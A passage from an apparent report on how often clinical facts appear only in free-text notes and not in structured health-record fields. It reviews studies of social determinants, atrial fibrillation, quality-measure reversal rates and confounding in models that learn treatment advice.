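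Guevara and colleagues also tested whether a patient's race or gender affects what a model finds. They had GPT-4 add these details to invented sentences, for example turning "widower" into "Hispanic widower". The added words don't change anyone's job or housing, so the model's label should stay the same. ChatGPT models from 2023 changed their label for 21.5% of sentences when the task was to find any social circumstance, and for 18.2% when it was to find adverse ones. The team's own models did so for 14.3% and 9.9%. On the first task, ChatGPT changed its label significantly more often when the added gender was female than when it was male. No other difference between groups was statistically significant, but the test was small, with 419 sentences for the first task and 253 for the second. The edits could also alter other wording slightly, so some label changes may have had nothing to do with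 race or gender. Still, a hospital that uses such a model to count social problems could get different totals for two groups of patients with the same problems.

Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, compared keyword rules, GPT models and codes in the record's fields on 226 passages from the notes of 171 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The rules reported a social circumstance in 225 of the passages, and three GPT models did so in 194 to 219. Looking back 12 months from each note, the team found a code for the relevant category in 14 cases (6%). They found a code in 133 cases (59%) when they accepted a broader list of social codes.

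The score of 225 is circular, because the team had used the same rules to select the passages. Against human labels for seven broad categories, the rules found only 68% of what they should have, compared with 84% for GPT-5 and 87% for GPT-5-mini when the models had five worked examples. For example, the rules missed "patient needs WIC" because the word list didn't include WIC, an American food program for mothers and young children. Some of the passages also describe good circumstances, such as adequate insurance or secure housing, so they contain no problem for a hospital to code. Only 42 of 500 unfiltered passages contained social information.

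Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Availability of Data on Social and Behavioral Determinants*, searched the records of a whole health system in Maryland. Diagnosis codes showed housing problems for 0.19% of patients, while a search for phrases in the notes found them for 3.0%, roughly 15 times the share. For money problems, the figures were 0.07% and 1.0%. But the codes covered 5.4 million patients since 2003, and the notes covered 1.2 million patients over less than two years, so the percentages come from different groups of patients.

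The Maryland records also had structured information that this comparison left out. Nurses completed an item on the patient's social relationships on 92% of about a million assessment forms. A researcher who compares notes only with diagnosis codes will miss these answers and overstate how much information appears only in the notes. The gap looks much smaller in *Leveraging natural language processing to augment structured social determinants of health data* (Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues, 2023), which took other structured sources into account. According to a summary by Guevara and colleagues, text was the only source for 10% to 30% of patients with tobacco, alcohol or homelessness risks.

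These rates also go out of date. Ryus, Janke and colleagues (2023) found in *A National Snapshot of Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Emergency Departments* that the share of American emergency visits with a Z code rose from 0.65% in 2016 to 1.17% in 2019. They did not look at the notes, so the increase could have come from staff coding more of what they already wrote down or asking more patients about their circumstances.

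### Atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation can be missing from the coded fields of a patient's record, even though hospitals have a financial reason to code heart conditions. Elkin, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Artificial Intelligence With Natural Language Processing*, searched the outpatient records of 96,681 patients at the University at Buffalo from 2010 to 2015 for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the common form that does not involve certain heart valve problems. They found 1,849 patients using codes alone. Adding the text raised the total to 2,722, so 32% of the patients were found only through the text.

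Clinicians then read the charts of 300 randomly chosen patients whom the search had flagged, and confirmed the condition in 264. The codes had identified 54% of the confirmed cases, and the codes and text together had identified all of them. The combined figure had to be 100%, because the sample excluded any patient whom both methods had missed. Several authors worked for Pfizer, which sells an anticoagulant and would benefit if doctors found more patients to treat.

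The reviewers also scored each patient's risk of stroke and of bleeding. Structured data identified 94% of the patients with two or more stroke-risk points, and adding text raised this to 98%. For high bleeding risk, structured data identified only 38% of patients, and adding text raised this to 81%. Adding text also produced more false alarms, lowering specificity for high bleeding risk from 95% to 78%. Some items in the bleeding score, such as past bleeds, heavy drinking and unstable warfarin readings, are things a doctor might mention in a note but never code.

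### Suicidal behavior in pregnancy

Kohane and colleagues' figure that about 10% of pregnant women with suicidal thoughts have a code for those thoughts comes from earlier research. *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (Zhong, Karlson and colleagues, 2018) shows how hard such a figure is to estimate. The study started with 275,843 women who had a pregnancy or delivery code in a Boston hospital system between 1996 and 2016. Codes flagged 196 of them for suicidal thoughts or acts during pregnancy or in the six weeks afterward. One researcher read the charts of 50 of those 196 women and confirmed 76%, which implies about 149 real cases.

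Processing every note would have taken too long, so the team sampled 5,880 women without such a code, matched to the coded women on age, race and how much care they had received. Removing hospital employees left 5,282. The software flagged 486 of these, and the chart reader confirmed 30 out of 100, which implies about 146 real cases.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that codes alone would have missed nearly half of the confirmed cases. That must be an underestimate, because the study used codes for everyone but notes for only about 2% of the women without a code. Scaling up the sample would give about 7,500 cases in the notes and put the share captured by codes at 2%, but this would overstate the number missed, because the sampled women resembled the coded ones and were probably at higher risk than average. The true share captured by codes is therefore likely to be between 2% and 50%. Kohane's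 10% is in that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

Some of these gaps have simple explanations. The code for suicidal thoughts did not exist until October 2005, almost halfway through the study period. The codes may also have captured the more severe cases, since 69% of women with a code had the relevant visit in an emergency department, compared with 17% of those flagged from notes.

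Most of the software's mistakes involved negation. Clinicians often recorded "suicidal behavior: none", and the software read this as a positive finding because its negation rules came from intensive-care discharge summaries, which have a different layout. It also attributed a father's threats to his daughter and treated a suicide attempt from 1996 as current. The researchers recommend using notes together with codes. *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, which describes a search of over 200 million notes at Vanderbilt, also reports that the combination gave the best results.

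### Smoking, obesity and addresses

Fields sometimes capture a fact better than notes do. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes*, compared the two for smoking and obesity in 503,025 patients at Mass General Brigham, using 19 million notes from 2019 and 2020. They identified obesity in 169,905 patients from heights and weights recorded in fields, and in 121,360 from notes. These were 84% and 60% of the 202,728 patients identified from either source. Staff routinely weigh patients, and a doctor may see no need to write "obese" when the chart already shows the weight. The comparison favored the fields, though, because the team accepted weight measurements from before 2019 but no notes that old.

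The notes were more complete for smoking. Of the 220,714 current or former smokers identified by either source, 94% were in the notes and 77% in the tobacco field. Every patient had an entry in that field, so the entry for the 50,318 smokers who appeared only in the notes must have been "never". The researchers checked 15 of these patients by hand and found that the notes supported smoking in 14. In such cases the field is wrong rather than empty. That may be worse for an automated system, because software can treat an empty field as unknown, but nothing in the field shows that a "never" is false.

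Fields are also reliable for facts that staff ask about at registration. In the Maryland records, Hatef and colleagues found a valid address or zip code for 95% of patients and a race for 90%. But only about half had an ethnicity recorded, so registration does not guarantee a complete field.

### Frailty and refusals

Geriatric syndromes are problems of old age with several causes, such as falls, frailty, incontinence and delirium. Insurance claims for some 18,000 older patients of one large American medical group showed a lack of social support in 0.03% of them, or about five people, which is almost certainly too low. In *Comparing clinician descriptions of frailty and geriatric syndromes using electronic health records*, Anzaldi, Davison and colleagues (2017) used notes to find patients whom clinicians had called "frail" and compared them with other older adults.

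Poor coding also makes it harder to test the software that reads the notes. *Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes*, a 2026 review, warns that codes are an unreliable standard for judging such software because clinicians often describe these syndromes without coding them. Researchers also disagree on what to count. The 12 studies in *Extracting geriatric syndromes from electronic health records*, another 2026 review, covered 31 syndromes and often defined the same one differently.

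Refusals matter more than any of these for the anticoagulant rule, but no figure seems to have been published for the share of treatment refusals that appear only in notes. The same seems true of goals of care, meaning what a seriously ill patient wants treatment to achieve, such as comfort rather than a longer life. Elkin and colleagues mention refusal only as a limitation, noting that some patients who qualify for an anticoagulant may not agree to take one. The study of emergency-department patients sent home without an anticoagulant counted refusals in the charts, but that count does not show whether the refusals were also coded. Researchers could measure the gap without much difficulty by reading the notes of a random sample of untreated patients, counting the refusals, and checking how many had the exception code.

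### Why an average would mislead

| Fact | Patients or passages counted | Share captured by the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse social circumstances | 48 cancer patients with one in their notes | 2% |
| Any social circumstance | 226 passages selected by keyword | 6% or 59%, depending on the code list |
| Suicidal behavior in pregnancy | Women in one Boston hospital system | Probably between 2% and 50% |
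| High bleeding risk | High-risk patients in a 300-chart review | 38% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2,722 patients flagged by codes or text | 68% (54% of cases confirmed in the chart review) |
| Tobacco, alcohol or homelessness risks | Patients with such a risk | 70% to 90% |
| Smoking, current or past | 220,714 patients identified by field or notes | 77% |
| Obesity | 202,728 patients identified by fields or notes | 84% |
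| High stroke risk | High-risk patients in the same 300-chart review | 94% |
| Address | 5.4 million patients | 95% |
| Treatment refusal or goals of care | None | Unknown |

An average of the last column would be meaningless, partly because these facts were not chosen at random. Researchers tend to study facts they already believe the fields miss, and have little reason to study ones the fields record well, such as patients' ages. Guevara and colleagues chose their categories after asking social workers, resource specialists and cancer doctors which circumstances matter but are hard to find in structured data.

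The choice of denominator also matters. Fields captured 84% of the obese patients whom *either* source identified. Guevara and colleagues counted only patients whose notes mention the fact. If Yang and colleagues had done the same, they would have excluded the 81,368 patients whose obesity appeared only in the fields. The share captured by fields would have dropped to 73% (88,537 of 121,360), and the notes-only share would have risen from 16% to 27%.

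Extraction errors inflate the gap further, since each fact wrongly extracted from the text is counted as missing from the fields. When Yang and colleagues checked 24 of the patients whose obesity appeared only in the notes, they confirmed 18. If that rate holds for the rest, about 8,200 of the 32,823 extra patients were mistakes, and the notes-only share is nearer 13% than 16%. This correction is rough because it is based on only 24 patients. In the pregnancy study, accepting the software's output without checking it would have more than tripled the number of cases counted in the notes.

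The biggest problem with these rates is that they don't account for relevance. In Seinen and colleagues' 87%, a mention of a sore throat counts as much as a mention of a serious bleed. Even a relevant fact may change nothing if the fields already contain enough to decide the case. The invented patient has five stroke-risk points. If her codes for high blood pressure and diabetes went missing, she would still have three from her age and sex, and the guidelines would still recommend an anticoagulant. This is probably part of the reason structured data performed so well on stroke risk in Buffalo, where two points were enough and everyone aged 75 or over had them from age alone. No other data would make up for losing her bleed or her refusal, because each is recorded in only one sentence of one note.

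## How often reading the notes overturns a verdict

Hospital quality measures are the most direct test of how often a fact recorded only in the notes changes a verdict. Each measure is an explicit objective that software calculates from the fields. Researchers can then read the notes for each apparent failure, meaning a case that looks like poor care from the fields alone, and judge it again. The reversal rate is the share of apparent failures whose verdict changes.

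Hospitals used to pay staff to do much of this reading as part of reporting. Electronic measures skip it, and the eCQI Resource Center's *eCQM Basics* (2026), a US government guide, lists the time saved on manual chart abstraction among their benefits. CMS intends to move all its quality measures to digital reporting, according to Maryland's hospital regulator (HSCRC, 2026). The reversal rate is therefore a rough guide to the errors that nobody will catch if the reading stops.

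### Early comparisons in heart disease

Persell, Wright and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing the validity of national quality measures for coronary artery disease*, tested seven measures on the patients of one large internal medicine practice. The measures covered drugs, blood pressure and cholesterol in patients with coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Whenever a patient appeared to fail a measure, the researchers read the free-text notes. Depending on the measure, 15% to 81% of these patients had met it or had a valid reason to be excluded.

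The practice's scores rose by 1.5 to 14.2 percentage points as a result. *Standardizing data input for electronic health records*, a summary of the study, gives aspirin as an example. Doctors wrote in their notes that they had told patients to take it, but did not add it to the medication list. People can buy aspirin without a prescription, so there may have been no order that would have put it on the list.

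*Exceptions to Outpatient Quality Measures for Coronary Artery Disease* (Kmetik, O'Toole and colleagues, 2011) was a larger study, covering 47,075 patients at five practices and four measures of whether doctors had prescribed a recommended drug. Reviewers read 592 randomly chosen records that the software had reported as failures, and in 74.6% of them found either a prescription or an exception that the software had missed. They also read 538 records reported as exceptions and agreed with the software on 92.6%. Reasons recorded in a field were therefore usually right, and most of the errors came from reasons and prescriptions that the software missed.

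Researchers at an academic internal medicine clinic applied the same method to 517 adults with heart failure. They checked whether doctors had measured the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. For patients with a fraction below 40%, they looked for a beta-blocker and either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, a similar drug. For those who also had atrial fibrillation, they looked for warfarin. The first two columns of figures below are the clinic's scores, and the last two are reversal rates calculated from them.

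| Measure | Score from fields | Score after reading notes | Reversal rate, denominator fixed | Reversal rate, all overturned patients leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction measured | 94.6% | 97.3% | 50% | 51% |
| Beta-blocker | 90.9% | 92.8% | 21% | 22% |
| ACE inhibitor or ARB | 93.9% | 98.7% | 79% | 80% |
| Warfarin for atrial fibrillation | 70.4% | 93.6% | 78% | 84% |

### From two scores to a reversal rate

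Each measure has two reversal rates because a verdict can change in two ways. If the notes show that a patient was taking the drug all along, the patient counts as a success instead of a failure and stays in the denominator. If the notes contain a valid exception, the patient drops out of the calculation.

Of every 100 patients who should be on warfarin, 70.4 are successes and 29.6 are failures according to the fields. If every patient whose verdict was overturned was really taking warfarin, the denominator stays at 100 and only 6.4 failures remain, so reading the notes overturns 23.2 of the 29.6 failure verdicts, or 78%. If those patients all had an exception instead, they leave the denominator, and the 70.4 successes make up 93.6% of the patients who remain. That means 75.2 patients remain and 24.8 have left, for a reversal rate of 84%.

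In general, with p for the score from fields and q for the score after reading, the fixed-denominator rate is

(q − p)/(1 − p)

and the other rate is the same figure divided by q. The true value lies somewhere between them. For warfarin it is probably close to 84%, because the main reason for the difference in scores was that the software had missed accepted reasons for not prescribing the drug.

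The beta-blocker figures come from the same clinic and record system but are very different. Of 9.1 apparent failures per 100 patients, 7.2 were still failures after the notes were read, which gives a fixed-denominator overturn rate of 21%. About four in five of the patients without a beta-blocker had no recorded reason for not taking one. Perhaps the usual reasons to avoid a beta-blocker, such as asthma, tend to have diagnosis codes, while a doctor's worry about bleeding does not.

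The ACE inhibitor row is the easiest to miss. The score rose by only 4.8 points, and the researchers described performance on this measure as similar with and without the notes, yet the notes overturned almost four in five of the failures. This rate is uncertain because it rests on few patients. The 6.1% who failed would be about 31 people even if the measure had applied to all 517 patients, and it applied only to those with a weak heart.

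### What the reviewers found in the charts

A reversal does not always mean that the decisive fact was only in a note. *Errors in Electronic Health Record–Based Data Query of Statin Prescriptions* (Shin, Ochuko and colleagues, 2018) gives the best breakdown of reversals. Software searched the records of 9,459 patients with coronary artery disease at the Emory Clinic in Georgia. For 1,338 of them, it found neither a statin, the standard cholesterol-lowering drug, nor an exemption. Two physicians independently reviewed 120 of these cases and found only 21 true failures to prescribe, so they reversed 82.5% of the verdicts they reviewed.

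| What the physicians found | Patients |
|---|---|
| No coronary disease of the kind the guideline covers | 55 |
| True failure to prescribe | 21 |
| Exemption written only in a note | 19 |
| Active statin prescription that the search had missed | 12 |
| Exemption in a field that the search had missed | 9 |
| Another illness for which the guideline takes no position on statins | 4 |

Of the 99 reversals, 19 clearly came from an exception recorded only in the notes. Another 21 did not depend on the notes, because the prescription or exemption was recorded in a field where a better search would have found it. The largest group was patients who should never have been in the calculation, including 18 whose catheter exams had found no serious artery blockage and 14 whose diagnosis rested only on a high calcium score from a scan. Some of that evidence was in test reports, which a search for diagnosis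 codes would miss.

*The feasibility and accuracy of evaluating lipid management performance metrics* (Danford, Navar-Boggan and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of cholesterol care, found a similar mixture of causes. The researchers picked 300 charts at random from 3,779 patients at a cardiology clinic and looked for reasons behind the apparent failures. Many of the failures were false. Some patients did not need the test or drug, or had a reason to avoid it, and the fields had recorded this wrongly. Others had been tested elsewhere, and in some cases the patient or the doctor had preferred a different treatment.

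More recent data suggest that these problems have lasted. An abstract from the *2025 AMA Research Challenge* describes 8,595 patients seen at a large academic center's cardiology clinics from 2022 to 2024. Researchers gave the patients' notes to the language model GPT-4o, which confirmed coronary disease in only 76% of the patients. According to the fields alone, 53.6% of the original group were taking a high-intensity statin. The figure rose to 61.4% when the researchers counted only the confirmed patients and added prescriptions found in the notes. Nearly all of that rise came from removing the unconfirmed patients, since the notes revealed only 59 extra prescriptions. Leaving out patients who could not tolerate statins raised the figure again, to 68.4%. The notes recorded intolerance in 804 patients for whom the fields did not.

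### Reasons that are not exceptions

Finding a reason in a note doesn't settle the verdict, because the rule may not accept that reason. Somani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasons for Oral Anticoagulation Nonprescription in Atrial Fibrillation*, studied the same decision as in the invented patient's case. Of 35,737 patients with atrial fibrillation in one health system, 7,712 had no active anticoagulant prescription. Three people labeled the reasons in the notes of a tenth of these patients. GPT-4 then read the notes of the rest and found a reason in 61.1% of them.

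The 61% is not a reversal rate. The most common reason (23.3%) was that the patient took an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, instead, and a reviewer who read that would usually confirm the failure. The next most common reasons were "therapeutic inertia" (21.0%), roughly a failure to move treatment forward when it was due, and having little atrial fibrillation (17.1%). Somani and colleagues conclude that the notes show practices that conflict with guidelines. The invented patient's refusal is different from these reasons because the measure explicitly accepts it.

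The reversal rate depends on which reasons a measure accepts, as the statin patients in the 2025 abstract show. For the 1,164 patients with high cholesterol and no high-intensity statin, the notes gave intolerance as the reason in 38.5% of cases, the patient's preference in 8.2%, the clinician's decision in 13.0%, and no reason in 40.4%. If a measure accepts intolerance and preference, the reversal rate is about 47%. If it also accepts any decision by a clinician, the rate is about 60%, but bad decisions by clinicians would then be hard to detect.

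### Measures that the fields handled well

For some measures, chart review overturns few verdicts. Walsh, Razzaghi and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Use of Data Drawn from the Electronic Health Record*, calculated measures of children's care in PCORnet, a network of health systems that convert their records to a common format. One measure was the share of children with sickle cell anemia who had a yearly ultrasound of the blood flow in the brain, which detects a high risk of stroke. Another was the share of children on antipsychotic drugs who had their blood sugar and cholesterol tested. When the fields showed no test, chart review overturned that result 11% of the time for the ultrasound and 14% for the blood tests.

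Most of the errors came from tests done elsewhere, whose results staff had scanned into the chart as images. Error rates varied between hospitals. One hospital appeared to have given the ultrasound to 49% of its eligible children, the lowest share of any large site, but chart review confirmed only 55% of its apparent failures. Correcting for this would raise its score to about 72%, though the correction could be well off because it rests on 18 charts, only about half of them apparent failures. Still, a ranking based on the structured fields would have placed this hospital lower partly because some of its patients had their scans elsewhere.

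Even when the chart confirmed that a child had not had an ultrasound, the child had not necessarily received poor care. Of the 102 children whom the measure counted as missing the test, 18 did not clinically need it, because five had had a stem cell transplant and 13 were receiving regular transfusions. The measure had no exception for either group, so its verdict on these children was wrong under the intended goal. If none of the 18 were among the children tested elsewhere, up to 29% of the flags were mistaken. Transplants and transfusions are normally recorded as codes, so a better rule might have excused these children without anyone opening a note.

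*Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* (White, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) presents two measures of antibiotic overuse in pneumonia, both designed to run entirely on structured fields. One counts patients who received antibiotics for longer than they needed. At a Michigan hospital, it flagged 281 patients, including 96% of the 278 whom chart reviewers had identified. That implies that chart review would overturn about 5% of its flags. Most of the measure's exclusions, such as a bacterium in a blood culture or a transfer to intensive care, are recorded in structured fields.

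The weakest exclusion was for patients who were still unstable after five days and might need longer treatment. Reviewers found 93 of them, and the measure found 27. The designers had dropped items such as heart rate and oxygen level from the definition because the fuller version was hard to run at all three health systems. In a larger set of Michigan patients, overuse was 54.5% under the simple definition and 53.7% under the full one, so they kept the simple one. This seems reasonable for comparing hospitals, but the simple version labeled 1,861 patients as overtreated and the full version 1,734, so about 7% of the simple version's flags came from the simplification alone.

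Walsh and colleagues chose measures that depend on discrete events, such as tests and prescriptions, because they expected the fields to capture these well. White and colleagues wrote their measures around fields they knew to be reliable. Neither study shows that fields are enough for a rule that depends on a doctor's reasons. Dentler, Cornet and colleagues (2014) instead started with existing rules. In *Influence of data quality on computed Dutch hospital quality indicators*, they tried to calculate ten national indicators of colorectal cancer surgery from one university hospital's records. Eight should have been fully computable, but only three were, because six of the 14 necessary items existed only as free text. For example, pathologists' written reports were the only record of how many lymph nodes they had examined.

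Even the indicators that could be computed were very inaccurate. According to a national register that surgeons filled in by hand, the hospital had discussed 100% of its rectal cancer patients at a specialist meeting before surgery. The figure computed from the fields was 70%, with 23 successes and ten failures. None of the ten was a failure in the register, because two had been discussed in time and the other eight were not among the patients the register included in this indicator.

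### Misjudged patients and misjudged flags

An error rate can refer to all the patients a measure covers or only to those it flags. The second is the reversal rate. The first is the share of all patients whom the fields wrongly count as failures, and it can be much lower because it equals the reversal rate multiplied by the share of patients flagged.

| Measure | Patients flagged | Flags overturned | All patients wrongly flagged |
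|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure measured (Persell and colleagues) | 2.4% | 67% | 1.6% |
| ACE inhibitor or ARB in heart failure | 6.1% | 79% to 80% | 5% |
| Statin in coronary disease (Shin and colleagues) | 14% | 82.5% | 12% |
| Warfarin in heart failure with atrial fibrillation | 30% | 78% to 84% | 23% to 25% |
| Ultrasound in sickle cell anemia (Walsh and colleagues) | 31% | 11% | 3% |
| Blood tests on antipsychotics (Walsh and colleagues) | 61% | 14% | 9% |

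Two thirds of the blood pressure measure's flags are wrong, even though it has the lowest error rate in the last column. The blood test measure wrongly flags more than five times as large a share of patients, but most of its flags are right.

Someone who wants to know how well a clinic performs overall can use the last column. If the fields misjudge 1.6% of patients, the score is off by 1.6 points, which may not matter. But a system that acts on flags deals only with the patients whom the fields marked as failures, so its error rate is the one in the middle column. A developer could truthfully report that the fields are right about blood pressure measurement for 98% of patients and still build a system that is wrong in two out of three of the cases it acts on.

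This happens because doctors have already treated most of the patients who have no reason to avoid the drug, so the exceptions are concentrated among the untreated. Kmetik and colleagues found that only 3.5% of patients for whom a drug was recommended had an exception and were not taking it, but that about three quarters of the apparent failures had an exception or a prescription that the software had missed. Exceptions look similarly uncommon in VUMC News' *AI finds patient-level statin barriers in clinical notes* (2026), which reports a search of one month's notes at Vanderbilt. Among all 47,192 adult patients, 6.4% had a documented intolerance to statins, 0.7% had a contraindication and 2.9% had put off or turned down the drug. Most of those adults probably had no flag of any kind, so a hospital could not use these figures to estimate how often a statin alert would be wrong.

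The share of flags that are wrong also rises as care improves. Suppose 5 out of 100 patients have a valid exception that appears only in notes, and none of the five takes the drug. If doctors treat 75 of the other 95, the software flags 25 people and 20% of the flags are wrong. If they treat 90 of the 95, it flags ten people and half of the flags are wrong. If a hospital trains a system on its flags and then closes the real gaps in care, most of the remaining flags will be wrong.

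### Flags that could do harm

A wrong flag may be harmless, since acting on it mostly wastes time if the patient has already received the care. In *Screening for Success*, a 2026 study at a community health center, staff contacted people whose records showed no up-to-date screening for colorectal cancer. Documentation discrepancies explained 243 apparent missed screenings. More than half of the 585 people staff reached agreed to be screened, so the calls seem to have been worthwhile despite the errors.

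Acting on a flag is more dangerous when the patient has a valid exception. The break-even threshold from the earlier section on objectives applies to the number of patients with exceptions divided by the total of those patients and the true failures. Patients who already take the drug are not counted.

At Emory, 28 of the 120 patients had an exemption, in a note or in a field, and 21 were true failures. If all 49 were given a prescription, 28 of the prescriptions, or 57%, would be wrongful. That is well below the 82.5% reversal rate, but still above the 25% threshold that applies when a wrongful prescription does three times as much harm as a correct one does good. Prescribing to all 49 would do more good than harm only if the harm to each exempt patient were less than three quarters of the benefit to each patient who had been missed. The harm could well be that small for a person who once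 had mild muscle aches on a statin. The calculation leaves out the 59 patients whom the guideline did not cover. If a needless prescription counts as a harm to them too, the share of wrongful prescriptions rises to 81%.

For warfarin in the heart-failure clinic, the share of flags that are wrong could be as high as 84%, since most of the reversals came from accepted reasons not to prescribe. Acting on every flag would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful prescription did less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one did good. Software that started the drug by itself would almost certainly fail that test, but a reminder might pass. *Provider survey to assess the usability and acceptability*, a 2026 study, describes such a reminder. Since March 2023, the system has identified patients with atrial fibrillation from their diagnosis codes, calculated a stroke score during the visit and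 shown it to the clinician. But if five out of six prompts were wrong, clinicians might start to dismiss all of them, including those that could prevent a stroke.

The threshold can't be applied to the 74.6% found by Kmetik and colleagues, because that figure combines prescriptions with exceptions. Whether a flag is harmless also depends on somebody noticing that the care has already happened. If a patient already takes aspirin on her doctor's spoken advice, a phone call won't harm her, but if software orders aspirin for her automatically, she may take it twice.

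### Apparent successes and other blind spots

In most of these studies, the reviewers read the notes only of patients who had failed, so reading could only raise a clinic's score. For *Accuracy of electronically reported 'meaningful use' clinical quality measures*, Pichardo, Dhopeshwarkar and colleagues (2013) instead sampled patients regardless of their verdict. They reviewed 1,154 patients of a community health center on 12 measures. Depending on the measure, 1% to 68% of apparent failures had received the recommended care, and 3% to 43% of apparent successes had not. The fields understated asthma treatment (38%, against 77% on review) and overstated cholesterol control in diabetes (57%, against 37%). The study checked only whether patients had received the care, so these figures don't account for exceptions.

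The Dutch records also had errors in both directions. The register did not confirm ten of the 31 apparent successes in obtaining complete images of the colon before surgery.

The patients at greatest risk can also be among the apparent successes. Kmetik and colleagues report that clinicians prescribed the recommended drug to many patients who had an exception to it. Some of those prescriptions were probably sensible, since a doctor can judge that the benefit outweighs an old side effect, but others may have been mistakes. A measure counts all of them as successes, so a reviewer who opens only the failures will never see them. If the invented patient's covering doctor restarted her warfarin without reading about the bleed, she would move from the failures to the successes.

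The reviewers may also have been generous. A reviewer who knows that a patient failed, and who works for the clinic being scored, has some motive to find an excuse. The two Emory physicians agreed very well (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two colleagues can be equally lenient. Walsh and colleagues' reviewers judged each chart before seeing the electronic result, which may partly explain their low reversal rates. At the other extreme, 297 Japanese hospitals explained their own departures from cervical cancer guidelines. *The Impact of Implementing Indicators of Quality of Oncological Care*, a 2025 review, reports that the hospitals gave clinically valid reasons for 44.5% to 90.9% of the departures, depending on the indicator.

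These studies are also not a national sample. Most took place at a single institution, often an academic one, and the five practices that Kmetik and colleagues studied were a convenience sample with no payment tied to their scores. The warfarin figures predate the newer anticoagulants, which many patients can take without the regular blood tests that warfarin requires, so some of the old reasons for refusing treatment no longer apply.

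Recording practices have also changed, sometimes because of the measures themselves. *Impact of a care process model on outcomes in emergency department patients*, a 2025 study of atrial fibrillation, found no documented contraindications to anticoagulants in its first two phases. After the hospital added an alert, clinicians documented one for 95 patients, or 11%. Refusal accounted for 15% of these and a history of falls for 13%. The most common entry, at 41%, was "provider discretion", which removes the patient from the calculation without recording why.

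## Notes-only confounders and learned treatment advice

Quality measures are used to judge doctors' past decisions. Software can also use those decisions to learn which treatment to advise for the next patient, by comparing how people fared under different treatments. Confounders such as frailty can distort that comparison, and some of them are recorded only in notes.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

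*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.) A program that learned readable rules was less accurate, but one of its rules revealed a problem by assigning patients with asthma a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

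People with asthma and pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

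Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern was still there, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed similar patterns. The model also predicted lower risk for patients who hadn't had a blood urea nitrogen test, which checks kidney function, probably because doctors skip it in people who look healthy. A doctor's unrecorded impression can therefore affect the data through the choices it leads to.

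Asthma had its own field in these data, so the problem was a wrong target, not a notes-only fact. The field also made the problem easy to find, since one rule had "asthma" in it. If asthma had been recorded only in notes, the model would have linked the low death rate to whatever fields tend to go with asthma, such as wheezing, and nobody could have fixed it by editing one weight.

### Risk under a stated treatment

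Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the term "target specification bias" for the general problem of a label that does not match the quantity decision makers want to predict. The pneumonia label recorded whether patients died under the care they actually received, but the physicians wanted to know the risk of death if every patient received the same care.

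This can happen even if every record is correct. Tal distinguishes it from data acquisition error, such as a clerk entering a survivor as dead, and from label bias, where the label fails to record the fact it should, as when a test misses a tumor. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had a different problem, because its developers could have picked a better label. In the pneumonia data, the label and the target are both deaths. No dataset contains the deaths that would have occurred under equal care, and hospitals would have had to withhold the extra treatment from people with asthma to collect one. Tal argues that cleaner data may even make the bias more pronounced, because the effect of the extra care is real.

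Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, as with the proxy labels described earlier, because a model that gave asthma patients the high risk they would face at home would score worse than one that rated them low-risk. So by the rough test from the section on objectives, this is a specification failure.

"Equal care" is still too vague for a goal because it doesn't say which care. An asthma patient with pneumonia has a high risk at home and a much lower one in intensive care, and the decision to admit depends on the difference. Tal suggests that physicians may want a separate prediction for each treatment. Other users may not want any of these predictions. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen under usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose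 treatment.

Tal borrows a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a cesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Scientists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Developers of medical software could likewise estimate how far actual care departed from equal care, but they would need to know why patients received different care. In the pneumonia project, physicians could explain the asthma rule when the computer scientists asked them, but if the reasons are scattered across thousands of notes, someone has to read the notes to find them.

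### A useless drug that appears to save lives

Frailty is a common reason for treating patients differently. *Individual treatment effect estimation in the presence of unobserved confounding using proxies*, a 2022 lung cancer study, describes the same problem with patients' overall fitness. Doctors give the most intensive treatments to patients who seem fit enough to tolerate them, and fit patients do better whatever the treatment. The doctor's impression of fitness is partly subjective, and nobody records it as such.

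Suppose 1,000 patients have identical fields, but half are frail. The death rate is 40% for frail patients and 10% for the others. A new drug has no effect on anyone. Doctors give it to 20% of the frail patients and 80% of the others.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Not frail | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
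| All | 500 | 80 (16%) | 500 | 170 (34%) |

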